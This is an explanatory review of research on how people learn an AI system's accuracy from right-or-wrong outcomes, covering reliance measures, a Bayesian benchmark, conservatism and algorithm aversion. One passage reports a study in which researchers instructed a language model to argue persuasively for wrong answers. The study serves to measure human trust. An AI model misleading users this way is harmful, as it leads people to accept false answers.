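# How people learn an AI system's accuracy from repeated outcomes

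## The learning task and what a faultless learner would do

People who use or supervise an AI system see some of its answers turn out right and others wrong. They use these outcomes to estimate how often the system is right, and the estimate affects how much they leave to it. Researchers have studied this kind of learning since the early 1990s, at first with automated machinery and human advisors and more recently with language models. They still disagree about how well people do it. Some of the disagreement is about people, but the rest arises because researchers measure different things or judge people by different standards.

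Suppose a company lets an AI model propose repairs to its billing software, and one engineer must approve them. She is the model's *overseer*, the person responsible for checking its output and deciding whether to accept it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes judges in much the same position, who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether or how it will execute. The engineer reads each repair and either accepts it or writes her own. Sometimes she learns afterwards whether the model was right, because a test ran overnight or a customer complained. She never hears anything about the other repairs. After some weeks she has seen twenty outcomes, and the model was right in nineteen of them. How often should she now expect it to be right?

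The model is her *advisor*, the term in this research for any person, algorithm or AI model whose answers someone receives and whose accuracy they try to judge. Each repair is one *trial*, which consists of a case, the advisor's answer, a decision and, in some designs, the correct answer. *Outcome feedback* is information, received after the decision, about whether the advisor was right. The engineer's feedback is also *selective*, because only some of her decisions reveal an outcome. If she discards a repair, nobody runs it, so she doesn't find out whether it would have worked.

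### How the experiments work

In a judge-advisor task, the participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, then sees the advisor's answer, then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advisor's estimate that the final answer moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advisor's estimate − first estimate)

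If the engineer guesses that a repair will save 40 milliseconds, the model forecasts 60, and she settles on 45, she has moved 5 of the 20 milliseconds between her guess and the forecast, a weight of 0.25. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, equivalently defines the weight of advice as the advice's share in a final answer that averages the earlier judgment and the advice. Some studies estimate the weight for a whole group. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting game in which the researchers fitted one set of weights to everyone who had received the same combination of recommendations. Players learned the outcome after every round in two blocks of the game and only after every four rounds in another.

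When the answer is yes or no, or A or B, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people agree with the system or switch to its answer. The formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) are typical. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. The two can differ widely. An engineer who agrees with the model from the start on eight cases out of ten, and never changes her mind, has an agreement fraction of 0.8 and a switch fraction of zero. For that reason, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure. Participants' own reports also suggest that people can agree with a model without relying on it much. In *Why not both?* (2023), people rated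 how far they had relied on a model from 1 to 7. In 29 percent of the trials where they and the model agreed, the rating was below 3, meaning they had mostly followed their own intuition and reached the same answer.

To count switches, an experimenter must record the person's answer before giving the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which recorded this first answer. They also point out that neither fraction shows whether following the advice was wise, because that depends on whether the advice was correct. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. Most of these studies score each interaction separately, so they provide little evidence about how reliance develops over time, which is what matters for learning.

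In accept-or-delegate tasks, the person chooses before seeing the advisor's answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three blocks of ten trials with what looked like a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30 percent of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent at planning a day's travel and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. On every trial, participants chose to answer alone or to let the AI answer. They then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, whatever they had chosen. A yes-or-no choice reveals a belief only coarsely. Someone who expects to get half the cases right herself has reason to delegate whether she thinks the AI's accuracy is 60 percent or 95 percent, so an experimenter who sees only the choice cannot tell which she believes.

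In other designs, researchers ask people directly to predict whether the AI will be right. When the question comes before the case appears, people are estimating the AI's general accuracy. Biswas and colleagues, for example, asked after every trial how likely the AI was to answer the next one correctly. Asking after people have seen the case and the AI's answer tests whether they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a separate skill, because a person can know that a model is right nine times in ten and still have no idea which answers are wrong.

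### Belief, trust and reliance

These designs yield measures that writers on the subject have often treated as interchangeable. *Perceived accuracy* is a person's estimate of how often the advisor is right, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A *trust rating* is how strongly a person agrees with a statement such as "I trust the system", with each person deciding what "trust" means. *Reliance* is how far the person follows the advisor. The weight of advice, the switch fraction and the choice to delegate all measure reliance.

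How much people rely on an AI can reasonably differ from how accurate they believe it is. An engineer who thinks the model is right 90 percent of the time, and that she is right 95 percent of the time, should seldom defer to it. Biswas and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were more self-confident delegated less.

People's ratings of trust in an automated aid can stay nearly constant even as they change how often they switch their answers after seeing the aid's. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people judge whether a field of coloured squares held more blue or more orange, at a ratio of 51 to 49. People could change their answer after seeing the aid's. Of the 80 people in the analysis, half worked with an aid that was right 50 percent of the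 time in the first block of fifty trials and improved by ten percentage points a block until it was always right. The other half worked with one that declined from 100 percent to 50. Every ten trials, people rated how far they could trust the aid. Average trust hardly changed in either group, but switching gradually increased as one aid improved and decreased as the other got worse.

In that experiment, people's ratings showed no sign that they had learned anything about the aid, but their switching suggested that they had learned a little. The difference between the two switching trends was statistically clear, although neither trend was clear on its own. Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge how they were doing, and that having to answer first may have changed how they saw the advice. Nobody asked people to estimate the aid's accuracy as a percentage,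 either, so perceived accuracy could have changed undetected.

The gap also appears when feedback is complete. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model and told them the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. These students noticed, and afterwards rated the assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. By the fourth question, it persuaded them in only 35 percent of disagreements. On the fifth, it persuaded them in 61 percent, though nothing it had done in between justified the increase. Jones and colleagues attributed the rise to the fifth question itself, which they had picked from those the student was least sure about. People will follow an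 advisor they consider unreliable when they have no more confidence in their own answer.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on the automation more. When experimenters raised an aid's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence on it, the reverse of what Holland and colleagues saw. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 between trust and switching, but it first sorted all interactions by the level of trust the person had last reported, and then correlated those levels with the average switch rate at each. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so trust and switching can rise together in the aggregate even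 if one person's rating is a poor guide to what that person will do.

Perceived accuracy is the most useful of these measures for studying how well people learn, because it is the only one that can be checked against a correct answer.

### The Bayesian benchmark

The right answer could be either the advisor's true accuracy, which the learner cannot see, or the estimate a faultless learner would hold, given a starting belief and the outcomes so far. Researchers call this estimate the *Bayesian benchmark*, and it takes only a short calculation when each outcome is either right or wrong.

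It takes two numbers to describe a starting belief. The starting estimate, p, is how often the learner expects the advisor to be right. The *prior strength*, S, is how many imagined past outcomes that belief is worth; the larger it is, the less each new outcome moves the belief. If the advisor then gives c correct answers in n trials:

new estimate = (S·p + c) / (S + n)

Suppose the engineer first expected the model to be right 70 percent of the time, and held that belief as firmly as if she had already watched it ten times. Then p is 0.70 and S is 10, so her starting belief counts as seven imagined successes and three imagined failures. Adding the nineteen real successes and one real failure gives 26 successes and 4 failures. Her new estimate is 26/30, or about 0.87.

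If the model's true accuracy is 0.95, the rate she observed, her estimate is eight points too low even though she reasoned correctly. The whole shortfall comes from the ten imagined outcomes, which make up a third of her evidence after twenty trials and count for less as real outcomes accumulate. The same record would have taken her to 0.93 with a prior strength of 2, but only to 0.77 with a prior strength of 50. A prior can also make an estimate too high. A learner who starts at 0.90 with a strength of 10 and sees an advisor get 12 of 20 right ends at 0.70, which is ten points too high if the advisor's true accuracy is the observed 0.60.

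Underrating a strong advisor therefore doesn't prove that a person learned badly. To show bad learning, an experimenter has to know the person's initial estimate and how confident they were in it. If the engineer reported 0.80 after her twenty outcomes, she would have raised her estimate by ten points, when the benchmark rises by nearly seventeen, so she would have learned too little from them. If she reported 0.87, she would have matched the benchmark, and any remaining error would come from what she believed beforehand.

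The formula can also run one outcome at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (S + n)

Here the outcome is 1 if the advisor was right and 0 if it was wrong, and n is the number of trials so far, including the latest. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The *learning rate* is the fraction of this error by which the estimate changes. The engineer's rate is 1/11 on the first trial and 1/30 on the twentieth, so a faultless learner who believes the advisor's accuracy is fixed responds less and less to each new outcome. An initial success would raise the engineer's estimate from 0.70 to 0.73, while an initial failure would lower it to 0.64, because she expects a success and is more surprised by a failure. Reacting more to errors than to successes is therefore partly what a faultless learner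 would do.

The single number summarizes a distribution of possible accuracies. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey of trust models, gives the general rule for updating this distribution. If a learner's belief starts as a beta distribution (a family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, then after s successes and f failures it should be Beta(s + α, f + β). The engineer starts at Beta(7, 3) and ends at Beta(26, 4), whose average is 0.87. Under that final distribution, the chance that the accuracy is 0.95 or more is only about 5 percent. So she is fairly confident that the model is less accurate than it is, and her confidence is justified given her starting belief.

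Biswas and colleagues estimated prior strength, S, by questioning people before each block. They asked how likely the AI was to be right, and then what people would believe if its next answer turned out correct, and if it turned out incorrect. Under the formula, the last two estimates differ by exactly 1/(S + 1). If someone would go to 73 percent after a correct answer and 64 percent after an incorrect one, the gap is nine points, or about 1/11, so S is about 10. Some participants' answers failed the checks, for instance by moving in the wrong direction, so the researchers also ran their analysis with assumed strengths of 5, 10 and 20.

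The same distribution can also describe real people if the weights are free to vary. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) estimates, for each person, how much a robot's success adds to the first parameter and how much its failure adds to the second. The faultless learner is the case where both amounts equal 1.

The formula rests on three assumptions. First, the advisor's accuracy stays constant, so old outcomes count as much as recent ones. Second, each trial is independent, so ten versions of one bug would not count as ten outcomes. Third, the outcomes the learner sees are a fair sample of all outcomes. The engineer's feedback may well violate the third assumption, because she hears mostly about repairs she accepted, and she accepted them because they looked right to her. When an assumption fails, a person who departs from the formula may be reasoning better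 than someone who follows it.

### Where the research began, and four views

Engineers and psychologists who worked on automation studied this subject first. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Lee and Moray reported in 1992 that operators' trust in an automated system rose after it succeeded and fell after it failed, and they built a time-series model of these changes. The practical worry in that decade was that people relied on automation too little or too much. *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, adopted Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms for these problems, *disuse* for relying too little on an automated aid and *misuse* for relying on it too much.

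Research on advice between people developed separately. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion and quickly form a view of an advisor's reputation. The two lines of work met in the study of algorithms. Jones and colleagues trace the idea of algorithm aversion to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. They also cite a 2019 finding, "algorithm appreciation", in which people trusted computers too much.

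This work has produced four views of how well people learn an advisor's accuracy. The first is that people learn too slowly and so underrate strong advisors, because of *conservatism*, which means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the Bayesian benchmark. The second is that people punish errors more than they credit successes, which leads to *algorithm aversion*, or avoiding an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, typically after seeing it err. The third is that people learn competently by correcting their prediction errors from one trial to the next. The fourth is that people misjudge advisors mainly because outcomes are missing, late or visible only after some decisions.

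## The view that people learn too slowly and underrate strong advisors

Ward Edwards argued in "Conservatism in Human Information Processing" (1968) that people revise their beliefs too cautiously, and researchers have since applied the idea to advisors. On this view, an overseer whose AI model is right 95 percent of the time may keep treating it as if it were right 80 percent of the time and replacing its good answers with her own.

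The view makes two claims, that people learn too slowly and that they underrate strong advisors, and either can be true without the other. Someone who starts out too optimistic and learns slowly will overrate an advisor for a long time. The engineer with nineteen successes learned at full speed but still underrated her advisor because of what she believed beforehand.

### Estimates that lag behind the true accuracy

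In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify vessels on a sea chart with an automated aid. For each vessel, a student chose one of six types using a set of rules and rated how likely that choice was to be right. The student then saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the correct answer. On the same screen, the student used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely the aid was to get the next vessel right. Each student gave 160 of these estimates, so the researchers could follow perceived accuracy from one outcome to the next.

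The researchers changed the aid's reliability without warning. In one experiment, it switched between 95 and 55 percent every forty vessels. Some students started at 95 percent and others at 55, while a comparison group had an aid that stayed at 75 percent. In another experiment, the researchers told everyone that the aid had been right 90 percent of the time in the past. It stayed at 90 percent for forty vessels, dropped to 70, 50 or 30 percent for the next forty, depending on the group, and returned to 90 percent for the last eighty. In a companion experiment, the aid started at either 90 or 60 percent for forty vessels and then changed to 75 percent for eighty more.

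On average, students' estimates of the aid's reliability moved toward the true level but lagged behind it and never fully reached it, so students underrated the aid when it was at its best. Their estimates were already inaccurate in the opening phase, before the aid's reliability changed. Students who had seen the aid do poorly also gave lower estimates later, when it was highly reliable.

Part of the shortfall was probably there from the start. In the alternating experiment, where the aid's accuracy started at 95, 75 or 55 percent, a learning model later fitted to each student's answers gives average starting estimates between 67 and 74 percent. For students who had been told 90 percent, the averages were between 77 and 84 percent. These figures are inferred from the whole run of answers, but they suggest that people discounted the aid's stated record before they had much experience with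 it.

A learner who updates perfectly but assumes that the aid's accuracy never changes would also have lagged behind its current accuracy. If she starts at 70 percent with a prior strength of 10, then after forty vessels at 95 percent she has seen 38 successes and her estimate is 45/50, or 90 percent. If the bad phase comes first, she has seen 60 successes in eighty vessels by the end of the good phase, and her estimate is only 67/90, or 74 percent. In the experiment with the single drop, a learner who started from the stated 90 percent with the same prior strength would finish at 85 percent if the aid had dropped to 70 percent, and at 76 percent if it had dropped to 30 percent.

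Anyone who gives old and new outcomes equal weight will show a lasting effect of a bad phase, so the effect doesn't prove that people learned badly. A learner who suspected that the aid might change would discount old outcomes and recover faster. The students did give the latest outcome a lot of weight, and this is one reason that models based on prediction errors fit their data better than the fixed-accuracy formula. The opening phases are better evidence because the aid had not yet changed. When the aid is 95 percent accurate, the starting belief in this example accounts for a shortfall of about five points after forty vessels, and a larger shortfall would need another explanation.

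### Updates half the size of the benchmark's

Researchers need to know how strongly people held their starting beliefs to show slow learning directly. In the experiment with the scripted assistant, Biswas and colleagues estimated this from how much people said one correct or incorrect answer would change their beliefs. They could then compare how far the benchmark would have moved with how far the person's report moved in up to 6,560 of the 7,200 trials, depending on how they handled replies that failed their checks.

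People updated in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have by the benchmark. If they had matched it, a regression of their changes on the benchmark's changes would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.52 for the 3,430 updates that passed the strictest checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers accepted more replies or assumed a prior strength where the replies made no sense.

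Over ten trials, slow learning distorts a person's estimate less than one might expect. Suppose someone starts at 70 percent with a prior strength of 10, and the AI gets nine of ten right. The benchmark rises to 80 percent. A person who learns at half speed, closing half as much of the gap between her estimate and each outcome, rises to about 76. She is fourteen points short of the AI's 90 percent, and ten of those points come from her starting belief. If the AI gets only three of ten right, the benchmark falls to 50 percent and she falls to about 58, so she overrates the AI by 28 points. Slow learning keeps people near their starting point, whether the advisor is better or worse than they expected.

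The delay caused by slow learning grows as outcomes accumulate. With the same starting belief, the benchmark's estimate comes within two points of a 90 percent advisor's accuracy after ninety outcomes. At half speed, the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of outcomes, so getting that close takes about a thousand. Nobody has shown that people keep learning at half speed for that long, since each task in the experiment lasted only ten trials.

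The measure of prior strength may also exaggerate the conservatism. Asking people what they would believe after a correct answer, and then after an incorrect one, encourages them to give a different number each time. If they overstated how much one answer would sway them, the estimate of their prior strength is too low and the benchmark's updates are too large. The slope of 0.52 most firmly establishes that people changed their beliefs about half as much as their own predictions implied.

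People's starting beliefs depended partly on the previous task. For every ten points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because their benchmark learner would start each task afresh. That standard is debatable, since the same assistant did all three tasks and its accuracy on one might well be evidence of its accuracy on the next.

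The size of the carryover is uncertain too. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the three points fell to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop may be because some people rate AI highly on everything. But this comparison is a weak test, because each person made only two transitions. The randomized order of the tasks gives better evidence. People who had just watched the AI get 90 percent right began the next task about five points higher than people who had just watched it get 30 percent right.

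General attitudes mattered at least as much. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation was associated with a starting estimate about eight points higher. Two overseers can therefore see the same ten outcomes, learn from them equally well and still disagree widely about the model.

Such disagreements affect whether people let the AI answer. In the same experiment, someone whose estimate was twenty points lower had roughly 30 percent lower odds of doing so.

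### Reports that do not move

Few participants took the half-sized step after every outcome that a slope of one half suggests. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their data from the same experiment and found that the reported number stayed exactly the same on 67.3 percent of trials and moved by less than five points on another 9 percent.

When the researchers kept only the trials on which people changed their answer, the slope rose from 0.49 to 0.95, close to the benchmark. If people had changed their answer on a random third of trials, each time by 0.95 of the benchmark's step, the overall slope would have been about 0.31. The actual slope was higher because people were more likely to change their answer when the outcome was further from what they expected.

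The slope of 0.95 doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, because the researchers selected trials based on how people's answers changed, which makes the slope steeper. For example, a faultless learner who rounds to the nearest ten, and whose belief should fall by four points on each trial, would answer 70 for a trial or two and then drop to 60. Judged only by the trials on which her answer changed, she would seem to overreact by a factor of two and a half. The researchers treat the figure as a description of the reports and don't claim that the underlying learning is close to Bayesian.

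A person's belief can change without changing the estimate she reports, because the warranted change can be tiny. If the engineer thinks the model is right 90 percent of the time, with a prior strength of 10, one more success should raise her estimate by 0.9 points. By her twentieth outcome, a success should add about a third of a point. If she answers in multiples of five, she is right to leave her answer unchanged in both cases. A failure on the first trial should lower her estimate by eight points, which is enough to change her answer. The reports in the experiment followed this pattern. They changed less often when the person already rated the AI highly, and less often after correct answers than after errors, even when the outcomes were equally surprising.

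Rounding could also make people underrate a strong advisor if they remember only the rounded number. Each success then raises their estimate by less than a full rounding step, so the gain is lost, while each failure lowers it by five or ten points. Over ten trials with nine successes, their estimate would drift downward while the benchmark stayed at 90 percent. If people remember the exact estimate and round only when they report it, the small gains add up and eventually appear in their answers.

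Fatigue or indifference could also explain why participants often left their reports unchanged. They gave four ratings after every trial, 120 in all, and leaving a rating unchanged takes less effort than reconsidering it. Participants changed their reports on about 37 percent of the first three trials of a task and on about 29 to 33 percent of the later ones. The decline is mild, and the benchmark's updates also get smaller over time.

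Still, neither rounding nor small steps can explain why some participants never changed their estimate in thirty trials. Their estimates stayed about 30 points away from the AI's accuracy on each task, while other people's errors fell from about 30 points to 21. Both groups saw equally surprising outcomes. An ideal learner who started at 70 percent and watched the AI fail seven times in ten would have lowered their estimate by twenty points, which would be visible even in answers rounded to the nearest ten. The participants who never changed their estimate either did not learn or did not report what they learned.

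The half-speed figure is therefore an average over people and trials that vary widely. A model with no updating best described 233 of the 656 ten-report sequences that the researchers classified. They caution against treating these labels as diagnoses. In simulations of ten-trial sequences, their method correctly identified the no-updating model only 60 percent of the time, and some other models only 4 percent of the time.

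### Advisors that people overrate

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people did not underrate good and bad advisors alike, which is evidence against a general tendency to underrate advisors. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed their own score and another player's, and they could earn a bonus for guessing the other player's score well. The other player was either a person or a language model. The researchers chose the strongest and weakest people from an earlier group and matched them with language models of about the same accuracy on each topic.

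A third of the participants never learned the scores, and they expected far more of the AI than of another person. On average, they guessed that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of twelve and that another person had beaten them by 0.8.

The other participants saw both real scores after every set. Their guesses about the other player changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all sixteen sets, they still rated the strong AI players about 0.6 questions higher than equally strong humans, and the weak AI players about 0.2 higher than equally weak humans. They also still overrated the weak players of both kinds, guessing about the same score for them as for themselves, although the weak players scored about three questions fewer than the average participant.

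The advantage people gave AI could be left over from a reasonable starting belief. Before feedback, they gave AI an advantage of about 2.2 questions over human players. By the last guess, after they had seen results for 180 questions, that gap had shrunk to 0.6 for strong players and 0.2 for weak ones. A perfect learner's gap would shrink by the same amount if its starting belief carried as much weight as results from about 67 questions for strong players and 18 for weak ones. These figures are rough because the starting gap comes from people who never received feedback, but neither is absurd for someone who had heard a lot about what AI can do.

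People started with high expectations and didn't lower them enough, so their overrating of weak players fits slow learning but not a general tendency to underrate advisors. Kelly and colleagues' experiment also differs from the vessel task in ways that may matter. People received a score for twelve questions at a time, which is easier to use than twelve separate outcomes, and they knew the kinds of question involved. Most people also expect a computer to do well in a trivia quiz.

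*Knowing When to Pass* provides behavioral evidence of undervaluing. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from a more reliable AI, a less reliable AI or none. The advice improved their decisions, but they undervalued it. When the AI was more reliable, people were more likely to follow its recommendations not to bet, but no more likely to follow its recommendations to bet. This result concerns how much people relied on the AI, so it does not show that they underrated its accuracy.

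### Why estimates of strong advisors come out low

Researchers have several explanations for low estimates of a strong advisor, and some have nothing to do with learning. People may start with low expectations or be slow to revise them. They may learn well but give answers too close to the middle of the scale, out of caution or because the slider starts at 50. The scale also ends at 100, so someone who believes the advisor is 95 percent accurate can answer far too low but only slightly too high. People may also give the advisor's errors too much weight.

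Simple versions of these explanations make different predictions. The table shows the average reports they predict, in percent. The first two learners start at 70 percent with a prior strength of 10. The other rows describe people whose beliefs no longer change with more outcomes.

| Explanation | 30% advisor, 40 outcomes | 60% advisor, 40 outcomes | 90% advisor, 40 outcomes | 90% advisor, 400 outcomes |
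|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting belief, faultless learning | 38 | 62 | 86 | 90 |
| Low starting belief, half-speed learning | 48 | 65 | 81 | 87 |
| Answers pulled one-fifth of the way to 50 | 34 | 58 | 82 | 82 |
| Answers that scatter by 14 points, cut off at 0 and 100 | 30 | 60 | 88 | 88 |
| Errors count double | 18 | 43 | 82 | 82 |

For an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time, every row falls between 81 and 88 percent after forty outcomes. An experiment with only strong advisors can therefore show that people underrate them but provide almost no evidence about why. The rows differ more when the advisor is mediocre or bad, or when people see hundreds of outcomes.

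Low starting beliefs are well documented in the vessel experiments, where the fitted starting estimates were well below the aid's best performance. They can't be the general rule, because Kelly and colleagues' participants began with high expectations of AI. The influence of a starting belief should also fade as outcomes accumulate. With a prior strength of 10, it has a fifth of the weight in a person's estimate after forty outcomes and about 2 percent after four hundred. If people still underrate an advisor by ten points after hundreds of outcomes, either they held the starting belief very firmly or something else is keeping their estimate low.

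The trivia experiment gives some support to the idea that people's estimates are pulled toward the middle. People recognized that players were better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences. Their estimates for each topic stayed close to the player's overall average, so they were too low where the player was strong and too high where the player was weak. This could be good reasoning, because each person had seen only four sets on each topic, and with so little evidence it makes sense to also use the player's results on other topics.

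The slider's starting point could produce a similar pull in the vessel experiments. Hutchinson and colleagues reset it to 50 before every judgment so that people would have to give a fresh answer. Researchers who later modelled these judgments excluded 20 of the 260 students, some for leaving the slider at 50 more than half the time. Milder forms of this habit, such as dragging the slider only most of the way, would remain in the data. Starting the slider at the previous answer would remove the pull toward 50, but leaving it there would then be the easiest response, so more reports would stay unchanged. Weak players were still overrated when Kelly and colleagues had people guess a score out of twelve, so the slider cannot be the only cause.

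The upper limit of the scale probably explains a few points of the underrating at most. The fourteen points of scatter in the table are typical of the fitted models' estimates for the vessel judgments. If a person believes the accuracy is 95 percent, her answers scatter by that much, and any answer over 100 becomes 100, then her average answer is about 92. At 75 percent the effect is negligible. Comparing medians would remove most of the effect, because capping the highest answers does not change which answer is in the middle.

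Giving errors too much weight would lower the estimate of any advisor that makes them. The figures in the table come from finding the point at which upward and downward changes cancel out. If r is the advisor's true accuracy and errors count k times as much as successes, the estimate settles at

r / (r + k·(1 − r))

With k equal to 2, the estimate for a 60 percent advisor settles at 43 percent, a far larger shortfall than for the 90 percent advisor. Heavier weight on errors therefore does not easily explain why people overrated the weak players in the trivia experiment after 180 questions. It could still operate alongside slow learning from high expectations, but it could not have been strong enough to cancel the resulting overestimate.

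No published experiment reported here separates all of these. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closest, because it tests weak, middling and strong performance and measures prior strength. But the AI was always weak at grammar and always strong at questions about pictures, so the tasks themselves could explain a difference between accuracy levels. A better design would give everyone the same task with an advisor that is right 30, 60 or 90 percent of the time, collect a starting estimate, and continue for several hundred outcomes. Starting the slider at 20 for some people and 80 for others would show how much its starting position affects their estimates.

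Two studies from 2026 vary some of the relevant factors. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examines the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates. Someone who reports 60, 70 and 80 percent for aids that are right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time is perfectly sensitive but badly calibrated, because every answer is ten points low. The study varies how much experience people have with a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. More experience should improve calibration if people's estimates are low because they started with low expectations, but should make little difference if the cause is how they use the scale. If people give errors too much weight because errors stand out, making errors more noticeable should lower estimates of an equally accurate aid.

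The other study examines whether people notice that an aid has got worse, rather than asking them for numerical estimates. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* is a new analysis of an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid whose reliability started at 75 or 90 percent, then either stayed the same or fell by five or ten points without warning. The analysis tracks when people first reported a change, over as many as 100 trials. Someone whose estimates are always ten points too low can still notice a change as well as anyone, so poor detection would be better evidence of slow learning than a low estimate on a slider.

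Choices could also help show whether a person's belief has stayed the same when their reported estimate has. An experimenter could have people choose between a bet on the AI's next answer and a bet with known odds, and find the odds at which they switch. If a person reports 70 percent for ten trials while their switching point rises from 70 to 80 percent, they have learned something that their reports left out. There is much stronger evidence that the belief did not change if both measures stay at 70.

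## The view that people punish errors more than they credit successes

If people give an advisor's errors too much weight, seeing more outcomes will not correct their estimate of the advisor's accuracy. Researchers who think people do this usually add that people are harder on algorithms than on other people. If they are right, an engineer may give up on a good model after seeing it make a few mistakes and go back to writing her own repairs, even though she makes more mistakes than the model.

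### Losing confidence after seeing errors

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw data on real past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and forecast how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. One group saw fifteen of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result. A second group made fifteen forecasts themselves with the same feedback, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth saw none.

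Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The model was the better choice, since people's average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the three experiments that used this task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

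The result also held when the model was much better than the people. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People who had seen the model perform were again less likely to bet on it. The same happened when another 354 people chose between the model and a different person's forecasts. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw forecasts from both the model and a person were among the least likely to choose the model, even though it had the smaller average error for 83 percent of them.

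Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the admissions task, people's confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 if they had not seen it perform and about 2.6 if they had. Their confidence in themselves hardly depended on what they had seen.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tracked people's trust in an automated aid after every outcome. The 75 participants memorized pictures and then picked out the familiar one from each of forty pairs. For each pair, they answered, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

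Some trials differed only in whether the aid was right. When a person's answer was wrong both before and after the recommendation, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 4.2. When the person was right both times, the changes were 1.2 points up and 3.7 down. Failures therefore changed trust about three times as much as successes did. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern when failures were much rarer. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, for instance, operators met only two pump faults in the main part.

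### The steps a faultless learner takes

Suppose a learner's current estimate is m, and S is the number of outcomes it is worth, counting both the imagined ones she started with and the real ones she has seen. By the updating formula, the next outcome changes her estimate by these amounts:

rise after a success = (1 − m) / (S + 1)

fall after a failure = m / (S + 1)

Dividing the fall by the rise gives m/(1 − m). Prior strength cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how accurate she thinks the advisor is. The table shows the rises and falls in percentage points when S is 10.

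| Current estimate | Rise after a success | Fall after a failure | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 8.6 | 19 |

A learner who rates her advisor at 90 percent should lower her estimate nine times as much after a failure as she raises it after a success. If her rating is right, the advisor succeeds nine times for every failure, so these changes cancel out on average. After a failure, she needs exactly nine successes to return to 90 percent, however strong her prior. At 95 percent, she needs nineteen. We should therefore expect anyone learning about a good advisor to gain trust slowly and lose it quickly.

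The drop can be larger if she thinks the algorithm might be perfect. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it never errs and a 50 percent chance that it is right 70 percent of the time. After ten successes, she is almost sure that it is perfect and puts the chance that its next answer is right at 99 percent. A single error rules out perfection, so her estimate falls to 70 percent. This is the correct update given her initial beliefs, although it would look like an overreaction to an observer.

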